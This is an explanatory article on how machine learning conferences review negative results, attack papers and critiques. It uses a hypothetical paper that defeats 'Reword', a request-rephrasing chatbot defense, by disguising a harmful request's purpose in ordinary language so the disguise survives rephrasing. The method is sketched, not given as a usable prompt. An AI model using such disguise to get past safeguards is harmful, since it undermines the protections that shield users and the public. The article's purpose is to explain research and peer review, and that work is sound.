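# How machine learning conferences review negative results, broken defenses and critiques

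## How conference review works and what papers about failures are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences. The three most prominent are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which each meet once a year. Each conference reviews ordinary research papers in its main track and often has separate tracks for datasets, position papers and similar submissions.

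Most main-track papers offer something new that works, such as a method that scores higher than earlier ones on a standard test. Some report a failure instead. They break a security measure that another team published, show that a safety technique does not do what people hoped, or argue that a popular idea is mistaken. These papers go through the same review as the rest.

In machine learning the conference paper is usually the finished publication, while in many other sciences a conference talk is a preview of the journal article that counts. Universities and company laboratories look at a candidate's list of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers when they hire, so a doctoral student who spends a year on a result that reviewers reject has a gap in that list.

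People have a lot at stake in these decisions, as the reviewing for ICLR 2026 showed. A malicious user extracted the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend acceptance or rejection) from OpenReview, the website on which the conferences run their reviewing, and released them. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes subsequent reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, as well as reviewers who felt pressure to change their scores. NeurIPS can penalize reviewers who grossly neglect the job by rejecting their own papers, and it did so in 11 cases in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

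### One submission, from deadline to decision

Suppose a team has broken a published defense, meaning a method for keeping a model behaving correctly when someone tries to make it fail, and wants to present the work at NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) required an abstract by May 4 and the full paper by May 6, with at most nine pages of main text. The paper had to leave out the team's names because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities.

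The team also had to pick a contribution type, a label that tells reviewers how to interpret the criteria. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists five: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. None is specifically for attacks, so the team had to decide whether breaking a defense counts as a negative result about that defense or as an ordinary contribution, which would go under General, where NeurIPS expects most papers to fall.

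Reviewers then bid on the papers they want to review, and software matches papers to people. NeurIPS relied less on bids in 2025 because some reviewers had colluded with authors. The program chairs, who run the whole process, thought that relying more on matching software probably added a different kind of noise.

The conflict-of-interest rules matter more than usual for a paper that attacks someone's work. They exclude any reviewer who has shared an institution or written original research with an author in the last three years, or who has a family, close personal or doctoral-advising tie to one. The inventors of the broken defense, who would know it better than anyone else in the reviewer pool, may have none of these ties. They could therefore end up reviewing the attack unless somebody declares a further conflict. NeurIPS allows such a declaration when the fairness of the review is at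 risk.

NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews, according to its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, and used the same timetable for the main track. It set aside another week in July for emergency reviews to replace missing ones. Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a rating of their own confidence.

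Next the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short assessment that draws on all the reviews. NeurIPS introduced this step as a pilot in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) so that authors would know what to focus on in their reply. The area chair warns the authors that the paper is likely to be rejected, lists the questions on which the decision depends, or, in relatively few cases, tells them that acceptance is likely. For the attack paper, one such question might be whether the team ran the defense with the settings its inventors recommended. If the authors answer every question successfully, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper.

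The authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results, but they may not revise the paper. Reviewers and the area chair can then ask them more questions before discussing the paper in private. In 2025 the program chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a tiring exchange with the authors, while staying silent or critical in the private discussion. Final scores are therefore a somewhat unreliable guide to what reviewers thought.

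The area chair now recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the decisions with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and then discusses the proposals with the program chairs. NeurIPS asks area chairs to give more weight to the content of reviews than to their scores. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to justify it as thoroughly as a full review would. This happens in both directions. NeurIPS reported that in 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. Other area chairs found serious problems after the authors had replied, and papers with high ratings were rejected as a result. Some of those authors complained that they had no chance to answer the new objections. The program chairs replied that another round would have added weeks to the schedule.

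The team heard the outcome on September 24. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the discussion with their authors. Rejected papers and their reviews stay private unless the authors choose within two weeks to release them, which limits what anyone can learn about rejected papers on failures. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, an independent tally, counts only the rejected papers whose authors opted in, and those authors are unlikely to be typical. ICLR is a better place to look for rejected papers on failures because it keeps all its rejected papers and their reviews public. Its 2026 scores need careful interpretation because, after the leak of names, the organizers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and asked newly assigned area chairs to work out where the discussion would have led.

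Most accepted papers become posters. A few also become talks, known as orals. NeurIPS 2025 had 87 orals, and its *Fact Sheet* (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 5,290 accepted papers. ICLR 2026 had 223 orals, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*. Awards are rarer. *NeurIPS 2026 Best Paper Awards* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the program chairs chose the main-track winners. They started with about 85 candidates, about 70 with high reviewer scores and about 15 nominated by an area chair. A vote cut the list to 14. The area chair of each remaining paper then argued its case on a call, and the program chairs picked four best papers and two runners-up. An attack on well-liked work may divide its reviewers, and a paper that does so would probably need an area chair's nomination to become a candidate.

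### How many papers get in

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions to the main track, or 24.5%. Some researchers suspected that good papers had been rejected for lack of room at the venue. The program chairs said that space had played a negligible role and that the number of accepted papers was comfortably below the venue's capacity.

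ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organizers rejected 779 for breaking rules. ICLR describes the 27.4% as a share of the papers that received a decision, but it accepted about 39% of those 13,763 papers. The 27.4% rate is the one comparable to the NeurIPS rate.

In *NeurIPS 2026*, an analysis for the computing company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) counted 7,896 accepted main-track papers at NeurIPS 2026, one and a half times as many as the year before. They put the figure for ICML 2026 at 6,352. They do not give the number of submissions to either conference, so their counts alone are not enough to calculate acceptance rates.

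Growth on this scale affects who reviews the papers. The 2025 main track of NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, or about 13 submissions for each area chair. More of the area chairs than before were new to the role. The program chairs acknowledged that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. This is a problem for a paper about a failure, because a reviewer who does not know the original method well will find it hard to tell whether the test was fair.

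None of these totals separates papers about failures from the rest. They give the odds for submissions in general, roughly one in four.

### The vocabulary of attack and defense

A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods, such as solving a set of programming problems or classifying a set of photographs. The state of the art is the best result reported on a benchmark so far. A baseline is an existing or simple method that authors run alongside their own to show how much the new idea adds.

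One of the best papers at NeurIPS 2026 follows the usual pattern. Boxin Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It beat its teacher, a much larger model, on three evaluations from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A reviewer can quickly see what the work achieved.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made small, deliberate changes to so that a model gets it wrong. The classic case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. With chatbots, the attacker more often words a request to get past the model's safeguards.

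A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense completely, including the parameters. Researchers test defenses against such an attacker because a defense that works only while its details stay secret may fail when they leak. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. For example, if a defense blurs every image before the classifier receives it, an adaptive attacker looks for changes to the image that survive blurring.

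The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. Suppose a defense cuts the success rate of a standard attack from 90% to 5%. A second team then studies the defense and builds an adaptive attack that brings the rate back up to 85%. The 5% figure was correct, but only for an attacker who had not studied the defense.

### Attacks, negative results and critiques

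That second team has written an attack paper, one whose main contribution is to defeat a defense or safeguard. The best-known example is a 2018 paper on "obfuscated gradients" by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who broke defenses from papers that ICLR had just accepted. Attack papers have an advantage with reviewers used to benchmarks because they usually report a striking number. An increase in attack success rate from 5% to 85%, for example, resembles a new state-of-the-art result.

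A negative result is a finding that a method does not work, an assumption is false or an expected effect does not appear. Embedded Arena, a NeurIPS 2026 paper in which AI agents had to fit vision models onto tiny, low-power chips, includes a small one. Sokolov and Kogan report that agents told only whether each run had passed or failed never got a particular object detector working on the device. When the researchers gave them readings from the chip, 27.5% of their attempts succeeded. Pass-or-fail feedback was not enough for this task, and the comparison suggests that the agents needed the chip readings.

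The comparison also separates a negative result from an experiment that merely did not work. Experiments often fail because of a bug, a badly chosen setting or too little data, and readers can't tell which from a bare report of failure. To turn a failure into a result, authors need to show that there was good reason to expect success and that they gave the method a fair chance, and preferably explain why it failed. NeurIPS accordingly defines a Negative Results paper as one whose main contribution lies "in understanding a negative result."

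An impossibility proof shows mathematically that something cannot hold in general under stated assumptions, so further experiments cannot overturn it. A runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2026 contains a result close to this. Qian Li and colleagues studied minimum description length, a rule that prefers whichever model gives the shortest total description, in bits, of itself and the data together. In practice, an algorithm may only get near the shortest description. They proved that if it misses by a fixed number of bits, the total prediction error still stays finite under the classical form of the rule. That guarantee can fail if the algorithm misses by a fixed percentage. Reviewers of such a paper check a proof, so it fits under the Theory label, and they have no reason to suspect that the result comes from a badly run experiment.

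A critique paper mainly argues that a popular technique, belief or earlier paper is wrong or overstated. One example is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yang Yue and colleagues, which NeurIPS lists among the best-paper runners-up of 2025. Many researchers believed that reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a language model for correct answers, teaches it to solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues found that, given enough tries at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained this way. This suggested that the training mostly helped the models find answers in fewer tries, when they could already find those answers without it.

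The three kinds overlap. Every successful attack is also a negative result about a defense, and a critique often rests on negative results. A paper's main contribution decides its label, so many papers that contain a criticism are not critique papers. Alex Cayco-Gajic and Arthur Pellegrino, who won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2026, pointed out that common ways of comparing the inner workings of two neural networks can miss real differences between them. But their main contribution is a new measure that detects those differences.

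## What the written review criteria say about failures and state-of-the-art gains

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish their questions for reviewers. None of the three requires a paper to introduce a new method or set a new state of the art, so in principle a careful paper about a failure can earn full credit. But the wording helps some of these papers more than others. ICML ties its accept grades to impact, and NeurIPS holds papers with the Negative Results label to a higher standard than ordinary papers.

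### The four criteria

NeurIPS reviewers rate papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML reviewers rate nearly the same things, but ICML calls the first two soundness and presentation. ICLR asks its reviewers to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is.

On quality, NeurIPS asks in its 2026 reviewing guidelines whether the paper is technically sound and complete, whether proofs or experiments support its claims, and whether the authors are honest about its weaknesses. A paper can meet all of these criteria without a new method. A team that claims to have broken a defense needs one attack that works on the real defense, not on a weakened copy of it. It is harder to show that a training technique doesn't help, because a critic can always ask about a setting the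 team did not try. Attack papers therefore start with an advantage on quality.

ICML reminds reviewers that soundness is distinct from impact. The same technical standard applies to modest and exciting papers. A reviewer who finds a refutation correct but unimportant should therefore lower the significance rating, not the soundness rating.

Both conferences note under clarity that a superbly written paper lets an expert reproduce its results. This matters more than usual for a paper about a failure, because the inventors of the criticized method have a strong reason to try. They will want to know which version of their code the critics ran, which settings they used and how many attempts they made. Under presentation, ICML also considers how well a paper relates itself to earlier work, so a critique that misstates the claim it disputes could lose credit there.

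The lack of an improvement can count against a paper when reviewers judge its significance. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them, whether the paper addresses a difficult task better than previous work, whether it advances understanding in a demonstrable way, and whether it offers unique data or unique conclusions about existing data. A paper that only reports a failure usually won't address a difficult task better than previous work, but it can meet the other criteria. NeurIPS doesn't specify how many of them a paper needs to meet, so each reviewer can decide how much the missing improvement matters. ICML is a little friendlier to these papers because it asks reviewers whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice," and a paper can advance one of these without the others.

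The most helpful guidance for papers about failures is under the originality criterion. NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. The NeurIPS call for papers also invites in-depth analysis that reveals limitations of existing methods beyond those the original papers covered.

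Originality also depends on who published first, and several teams may break the same popular defense within months. For 2026, NeurIPS generally treats papers that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject a May submission because of them. Authors must still cite and discuss them. ICLR uses a window of two months before its deadline and does not require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints.

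### State-of-the-art results and the overall score

ICLR addresses state-of-the-art results most directly. It tells reviewers that significance "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results," and repeats in a question-and-answer section that their absence is not by itself grounds for rejection. ICLR considers a submission valuable when it convincingly demonstrates "new, relevant, impactful knowledge." The words "by itself" still allow a reviewer to mention weak results alongside other problems.

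One of the sample reviews that ICLR offers as a model recommends rejecting a paper on a new reinforcement learning algorithm, mainly because the paper justified the algorithm poorly and its experiments were unclear. The reviewer also points out that an established algorithm did better on the video game Pong. That comparison was fair because the paper was proposing an improvement. A paper arguing that a method fails does not propose one, so a reviewer who complains that it beats no baseline has misunderstood its purpose.

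ICLR tries to prevent this misunderstanding by asking reviewers to identify a paper's objective before judging it. Its examples are addressing a known problem better, drawing attention to a new one, and introducing or explaining a theoretical finding. The examples don't include showing that an accepted solution doesn't work, although that could reasonably count as drawing attention to a problem.

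NeurIPS mentions state-of-the-art results mainly in its advice to area chairs, where it asks them to counter reviewers' biases against unfashionable subjects and to remember that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results." This excuses weak results because the method may improve later. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a refutation, which has no new method to improve. It has to be defended on the grounds that the knowledge is valuable now, an argument that ICLR's wording supports.

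The overall score still depends on impact. At ICML, a 5 (accept) goes to a technically solid paper with high impact in one sub-area of AI or at least moderate impact in two or more areas. A 4 (weak accept) goes to a paper that has some weaknesses but advances a sub-area with a contribution "that others are likely to build on." A 3 (weak reject) goes to a paper that needs revision before others can build on it.

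It is fairly clear what building on an attack means, because the designers of later defenses can use the attack as a test. The meaning is less obvious for a critique, which may have its greatest effect when researchers read it and stop using a technique. They may then write nothing that visibly builds on it, so a reviewer who takes ICML's phrase literally could underrate the critique.

ICML gives area chairs a test that looks easier to pass. They should accept papers that are sound and well written, do not repeat earlier work, and are "useful to at least some fraction of the ICML community." A sound refutation of a method that a few hundred people use would seem to qualify. ICML presents this test as a summary of the reviewers' scale, but the two could lead to different decisions on a correct paper with a small audience. An area chair who sides with such a paper against its reviewers needs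 especially solid reasons. ICML also asks area chairs to argue from the criteria rather than write that a paper "does not pass the bar," so an area chair who wants to reject a refutation has to name what is wrong with it.

NeurIPS's scale differs most from ICML's in the middle. Its 4 (borderline accept) requires only that the reasons to accept a solid paper outweigh the reasons to reject it, and doesn't mention others building on the work. For a 5, the first version of the 2026 handbook asked for "high impact on at least one sub-area of AI," and a later version that year replaced "high impact" with "high potential value." The new wording makes it easier for reviewers to credit a result before anyone has acted on it, which helps recent refutations and recent methods equally.

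Both conferences give "well-known results" as an example of what deserves a 1, the lowest score. This could hurt a paper about a failure that experts had long suspected. A suspicion is different from a result, so such a paper would benefit from showing that nobody had demonstrated the failure before.

### Five ways to read the same criteria

NeurIPS introduced its contribution types for 2026. The first version of the handbook had one set of criteria in the review form, with supplementary guidance for each type to follow. The later version refers reviewers to the guidelines for each type, and reviewers must select the paper's type on the form to confirm that they have read the guidelines. All types use the same form and scoring scale.

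Reviewers judge General papers by the usual criteria. For Theory papers, correct proofs matter most, experiments are optional, and a new algorithm need not outperform the best applied methods. Use-Inspired papers must start from a real need outside the NeurIPS community, such as estimating the height of forests. They may apply existing methods if they analyze why particular choices are "effective or ineffective," so they can include a useful failure even though their main contribution lies elsewhere.

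Concept & Feasibility is for highly novel ideas that are too large for a single paper to validate. NeurIPS sets a high bar for the significance and originality of these ideas, but it doesn't expect the paper to test them fully. The claims the paper does make still need strong support.

Negative Results papers face the same high bar, with no allowance for incomplete evidence. On quality, they must meet the General standard and also ground the result in deeper analysis, rather than only report that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. This analysis can be a rigorous proof, a well-reasoned conjecture supported by careful experiments, or a combination. On significance, the result should change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they ought to approach it differently. NeurIPS adds that a failure "relating to something few people would need or want is not significant."

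To count as original, the result has to surprise people. NeurIPS asks that it "run counter to a popularly held understanding". Its example of a result that does not is that a linear classifier cannot follow a curved boundary. Such a classifier separates two classes with a straight line, or with a flat surface when the data have more dimensions. One can prove this limitation rigorously and explain it clearly, and it matters a great deal, but it isn't original because readers either know it already or would be unsurprised to hear it.

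The one concession is that authors can leave fixing the problem to future work. The written criteria don't require General papers to offer a fix either. The benefit of the Negative Results label is that reviewers know from the start that the failure is the contribution, and they have written instructions not to demand a solution. In exchange, authors accept stricter standards on every criterion except clarity, which is three of the four.

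*A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that authors, reviewers and program chairs can't change a paper's contribution type after submission, because reviewers base their recommendations on it. If authors submitted the same paper under two types, NeurIPS would reject both submissions without review. NeurIPS tells authors to choose General when none of the other types seems quite right. A team with a plainly negative main result is therefore supposed to choose Negative Results, but a team whose paper falls between the types has good reason to prefer General.

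### The example papers

To help authors choose, NeurIPS listed well-known papers and the type that would suit each, including two for Negative Results. One is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerns scores that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. People had proposed several reasonable-sounding definitions of a fair score, and the paper proves that a score generally cannot satisfy three of them at once.

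The core of the proof is short. The first condition is calibration, which means that among people with a score of 0.7, in either of two groups, 70% really do reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who do, and *y* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*, so

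*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = *p*(1 − *x*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of the other reoffend, and that reoffenders in both groups score 0.7 on average. Then people who don't reoffend must average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second, which violates the third condition. The conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

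The impossibility proof contradicted the hope that a well-designed score could be fair in every sense, and no amount of better engineering can get around it. NeurIPS describes it as a negative, rigorous and surprising result that did not need an experiment. An impossibility proof does not automatically belong under Theory. The label depends on whether the main contribution is the theoretical analysis or the negative finding that follows from it, and the two can be hard to separate. NeurIPS puts *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke under Theory, although it also proves something of a limitation. It shows that a model needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than it needs just to fit them.

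The other example is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. Using experiments on partly artificial data and a theoretical analysis, they found that the standard explanations for why models do well on new data did not work for neural networks. They also speculated that the training algorithm might explain why neural networks do well, but NeurIPS treats the negative finding as the paper's main argument. A Negative Results paper can therefore show that an explanation fails without proving a replacement.

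Each example overturned an idea that many researchers held. Neither was an attack paper or concerned only one team's method. An attack on a single defense seems small by comparison, however strong its results. An attack paper would be more like these examples if it broke many defenses that relied on the same assumption and explained why the assumption was wrong. The examples suggest the scale of finding that the organizers had in mind, but there are only two of them, and NeurIPS doesn't rule out attacks on single defenses.

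Authors also have to consider other tracks. NeurIPS lists *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) by Yu Gu and colleagues, which reports negative results about medical AI, under the Evaluations & Datasets Track because it focuses on experimental evaluation. That track has separate reviewing guidelines. A paper that retests twenty published defenses with stronger attacks might also belong there, especially if its main contribution is the evaluation rather than a new explanation. NeurIPS suggests the Position Paper Track for critiques that mainly argue for a change of course. Its example is a 2025 paper arguing that graph learning, the study of data about connected objects, will lose relevance because of its poor benchmarks.

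### An attack paper under two labels

Suppose ICLR has published a paper on a defense called Reword, which uses a second model to rephrase every request before a chatbot sees it. One standard attack adds strings of odd characters to a harmful request, and the rephrasing removes them. The paper reports that Reword cut this attack's success rate from 88% to 6%.

Another team designs an adaptive attack but proposes no fix. The attack disguises the purpose of the request in ordinary language instead of adding odd characters, and the disguise survives rephrasing because the second model is meant to preserve meaning. The team runs the inventors' own code with the recommended settings and raises the success rate to 81%. It then varies how heavily the second model rephrases. Light rephrasing stops almost none of the attacks, while heavy rephrasing stops most of them but distorts ordinary requests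 so badly that the chatbot becomes much less useful.

The ratings below, on the NeurIPS scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), are one reading of the conference's guidelines, and reviewers could reasonably disagree with them. NeurIPS has not published an assessment of this kind.

| Criterion | As General | As Negative Results |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4. The team tested the real defense fairly, and the result contradicts the published claim. | 3. The experiment on heavier and lighter rephrasing supplies the deeper analysis. Some reviewers would want it repeated on more chatbots. |
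| Clarity | 3. An expert could repeat the attack. | 3. The standard is the same. |
| Significance | 3. People who use Reword learn that it fails, and designers of later defenses can test against the attack. | 2. The paper changes what people think of one defense, and perhaps not how they approach the larger problem. |
| Originality | 3. The attack is new, and the analysis reveals a property of an existing method. | 2. Many researchers would expect a defense to fail against an attack designed for it. |

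On these ratings, the paper has a decent chance of acceptance as a General submission, with an overall score of perhaps 4 or 5, but would probably get a 3 as a Negative Results submission. The team's choice between the two in May may have decided the outcome.

Some changes to the paper would narrow the gap. Suppose the team broke eight defenses from different groups, all of which altered the request before the chatbot saw it, and showed that they all faced the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. Suppose it also cited recent papers that treated this approach as promising. The paper would then contradict a documented belief, and its significance and originality scores as a Negative Results paper might rise to 3 or 4.

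If the team left out the analysis and reported only the jump from 6% to 81%, a General paper would still support its narrow claim, though it would offer less insight. A Negative Results paper would struggle in review, because NeurIPS wants more than an observation. The team could argue that this rule applies to experiments that turn out badly, and that its attack succeeded. The guidelines are unclear on this, which is another reason to submit a straightforward attack as a General paper.

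The ethical requirements are the same whatever the label. NeurIPS expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. It reserves its two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and lists such considerations as a possible reason for the lowest score. A team that attacks a system in real use therefore needs to explain how it handled disclosure, however strong its results are.

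### Whether a higher bar makes sense

The simplest argument for holding negative results to a higher standard is that failures are easy to produce. Anyone can combine two ideas that don't fit together, choose a poor setting and report that nothing improved. NeurIPS already struggles to find enough experienced reviewers for more than 20,000 submissions, and if it treated every failed experiment as a contribution, the supply of papers would be almost unlimited. The significance requirement excludes failures that nobody needs to know about, and the requirement for deeper analysis excludes many that come from bugs.

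There is also a statistical reason to demand stronger evidence for a surprising failure. Suppose that a typical experiment reports failure for 90% of the methods that don't work and, because of bugs and bad settings, for 10% of those that do. If 80% of methods of some kind don't work, a reported failure is correct about 97% of the time. If only 20% don't work, it is correct about 69% of the time. Negative results that contradict a well-founded belief are thus more likely to be mistakes, unless the experiments were better than usual. This supports NeurIPS's demand for deeper analysis. Reviewers who selected papers for surprise alone would also favor the less reliable ones.

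Requiring failures to be surprising can also add to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to appear more often than equally sound negative ones. This can happen even when every reviewer is fair and careful. Suppose 20 teams separately test a technique that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. On average, one team will see one. Because nobody expected the technique to work, that team's positive result is surprising, while reviewers can dismiss the other teams' failures as unsurprising. If reviewers accept the lucky team's paper and reject the rest, readers will find one success and no failures in the literature.

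Some expected failures also matter to people making decisions. Many researchers may suspect that a safeguard is weak while companies continue to rely on it. A paper that rigorously demonstrated the weakness would give engineers a measured failure rate, which they could use to decide whether to add another layer of protection. Under NeurIPS's wording, such a paper could score well on significance but poorly on originality, because a result does not count as original if readers would be "unsurprised to hear it," whether it is a textbook fact or a suspicion that nobody has tested.

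ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") is a workshop series whose organizers make a related complaint in their 2026 proposal. They argue that researchers find it hard to share what they learn about the limitations of language models when they can't turn it into an immediate improvement. Sometimes academics lack the computing power, and sometimes the solution they tried didn't work. NeurIPS's rule that no fix is necessary helps a team that has found an important and unexpected limitation, but it does little for one that tried a sensible solution and found, as colleagues had predicted, that it didn't help.

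The higher standards for quality and significance seem easier to defend than the one for surprise. They address the real dangers, bugs and irrelevance, and a team can meet them by doing better work. Surprise depends on what reviewers already believed, which a team can do little about, and a convincing explanation may leave reviewers feeling that they had expected the result all along. Authors can protect themselves somewhat by documenting the belief they contradict, as the hypothetical team did when it cited papers that called the approach promising.

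Authors can still submit a sound but expected failure under the General label if they can present it as an analysis of an existing method. General reviewers are supposed to credit new insight into existing methods and are not told to look for surprise. How much the higher bar hurts such papers therefore depends partly on whether reviewers follow the General guidelines or expect an improvement without saying so.

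Acceptance rates for each contribution type would help show whether the bar has any effect, but NeurIPS had not published submission or acceptance counts by type by early December 2026. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) reported how many tutorials and Journal Track papers it had accepted, but gave no figures for the types. Sokolov and Kogan's count of accepted main-track papers does not separate the types either. Outsiders might count the accepted Negative Results papers from the public reviews, if those show the type that reviewers selected on the form. They could not calculate an acceptance rate, because most rejected papers stay private. Even official rates might not show the bar's effect clearly, because authors choose their own labels and the papers under each may differ in strength.

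## How reviewers treat positive and negative results in practice

If reviewers applied the written criteria literally, a careful paper about a failure would get a fair chance, but it is hard to find out whether they do. Studies of machine learning have mostly counted what authors and reviewers write, which shows what people care about but not how a reviewer would have treated the same paper with the opposite result. The experiments that make this comparison come from psychology and medicine.

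### What machine learning papers and their reviewers emphasize

To study which values influential papers express, Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated by hand the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that the annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A 2021 version of the study covered 100 papers. Performance was the most common value, present in 87% of them, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022).

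This is weak evidence about reviewers, though it fits the common impression that the field prizes performance. Every paper in the sample had passed review and then become famous, so the study can't show what happened to papers that reported no performance gain. Researchers who value performance may also report failures, for example by showing that a defense's accuracy collapses under attack.

In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and used a language model to sort the comments. Reviewers tended to criticize low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and to praise high-rated ones for novelty and sound methods. A paper about a failure can do well on all of these, but "novelty" is vague enough that a reviewer who feels the authors haven't made anything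 can say the paper lacks it.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often such judgments matter. It describes software that revises papers in response to AI-written reviews. To see what revision could fix, the developers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classify every criticism of 500 randomly chosen rejected ICLR papers. Problems of execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, accounted for 48% of the rejections, insufficient novelty or significance for 35%, and both together for 17%. In a separate test, the software resolved 128 of 150 execution problems but only 2 of 18 objections to the idea itself. An AI reviewer judged those revisions, and 18 objections is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. It matters for papers about failures because adding an experiment won't persuade a reviewer who thinks that showing a failure is no contribution.

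In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analyzed reviewer disagreement, authors' replies, submission timing and writing across 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, but their research questions did not include whether a paper's results were positive. One of their findings is relevant to papers that divide reviewers, as an attack on a popular method might. Among papers with an average score above 6, the rejected ones had more varied scores than the accepted ones, which suggests that one very negative review can lead to the rejection of a paper the other reviewers like. Among papers averaging below 5, the accepted ones had more varied scores, so an enthusiastic reviewer can sometimes get a paper accepted despite low scores from others.

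### Complaints about "not state of the art"

The best records of reviewers dismissing papers for not improving on earlier results come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. NLP overlaps heavily with machine learning but has its own conferences. The best known is ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ACL gives its reviewers a list of 14 shortcuts to avoid, including rejecting a paper because it is "not SOTA" (state of the art).

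ACL 2023 let authors flag reviews for specific problems, and they flagged 12.9% of all reviews (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023, *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*). The most common complaint, made about roughly 678 reviews or 5.4% of all reviews, was that the reviewer relied on shortcuts such as "not novel," "not surprising," "too simple" or "not SOTA." The program chairs did not count "not SOTA" separately, so it could account for any number of those 678 reviews. Authors also flagged 152 reviews for not matching the paper's type of contribution, the mistake that NeurIPS's labels are meant to prevent.

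Authors are not neutral judges of the reviews they receive. In a summary of the report, ACL noted that authors complained most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, so a flag may mean that the reviewer was lazy or just that the reviewer was negative.

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview*, relied on outside experts instead. They used GPT-4 to pick out passages that might dismiss a paper on superficial grounds from 684 NLP reviews from 2022, and experts then labeled 500 of these passages. The most frequent type was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about insufficient novelty and about language errors. "Not SOTA" was not among the top three. The experts found the labels hard to apply. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 on the first 50 passages and rose to 0.52 on a later set, after the team had improved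 the guidelines and added examples.

Requests for extra experiments may threaten a negative result more than an open demand for a gain, since there is always another setting to try. Reviewers can also dismiss a negative result as unsurprising. In one passage from the dataset, a reviewer noted that transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another, had brought no significant improvement, and added that this was not surprising. The NLP guidelines discourage that response because a finding can look obvious in retrospect even if the community didn't already know it. NeurIPS requires Negative Results papers to be surprising, which gives reviewers a reason to respond this way.

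Rogers and colleagues, however, found that ACL 2023 accepted 66.25% of reproduction studies, which repeat earlier work to see whether its results hold, compared with 46.51% of all other papers. It accepted 46.66% of ordinary engineering experiments, the type of contribution most likely to report a new state of the art.

That is a large difference, but it comes from only about 80 reproduction papers. Some of them probably confirmed the original results, so the rate for refutations alone could be quite different. ACL had also tried to give each paper to reviewers who had expressed interest in its type of contribution, and the figure includes papers accepted for Findings, a second tier of publication for sound work. The figure is evidence against the idea that reviewers will reject any paper that doesn't report a gain. It doesn't show that refutations have an advantage, much less that NeurIPS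 or ICML would treat them as well as ACL did.

### What AI-written reviews might change

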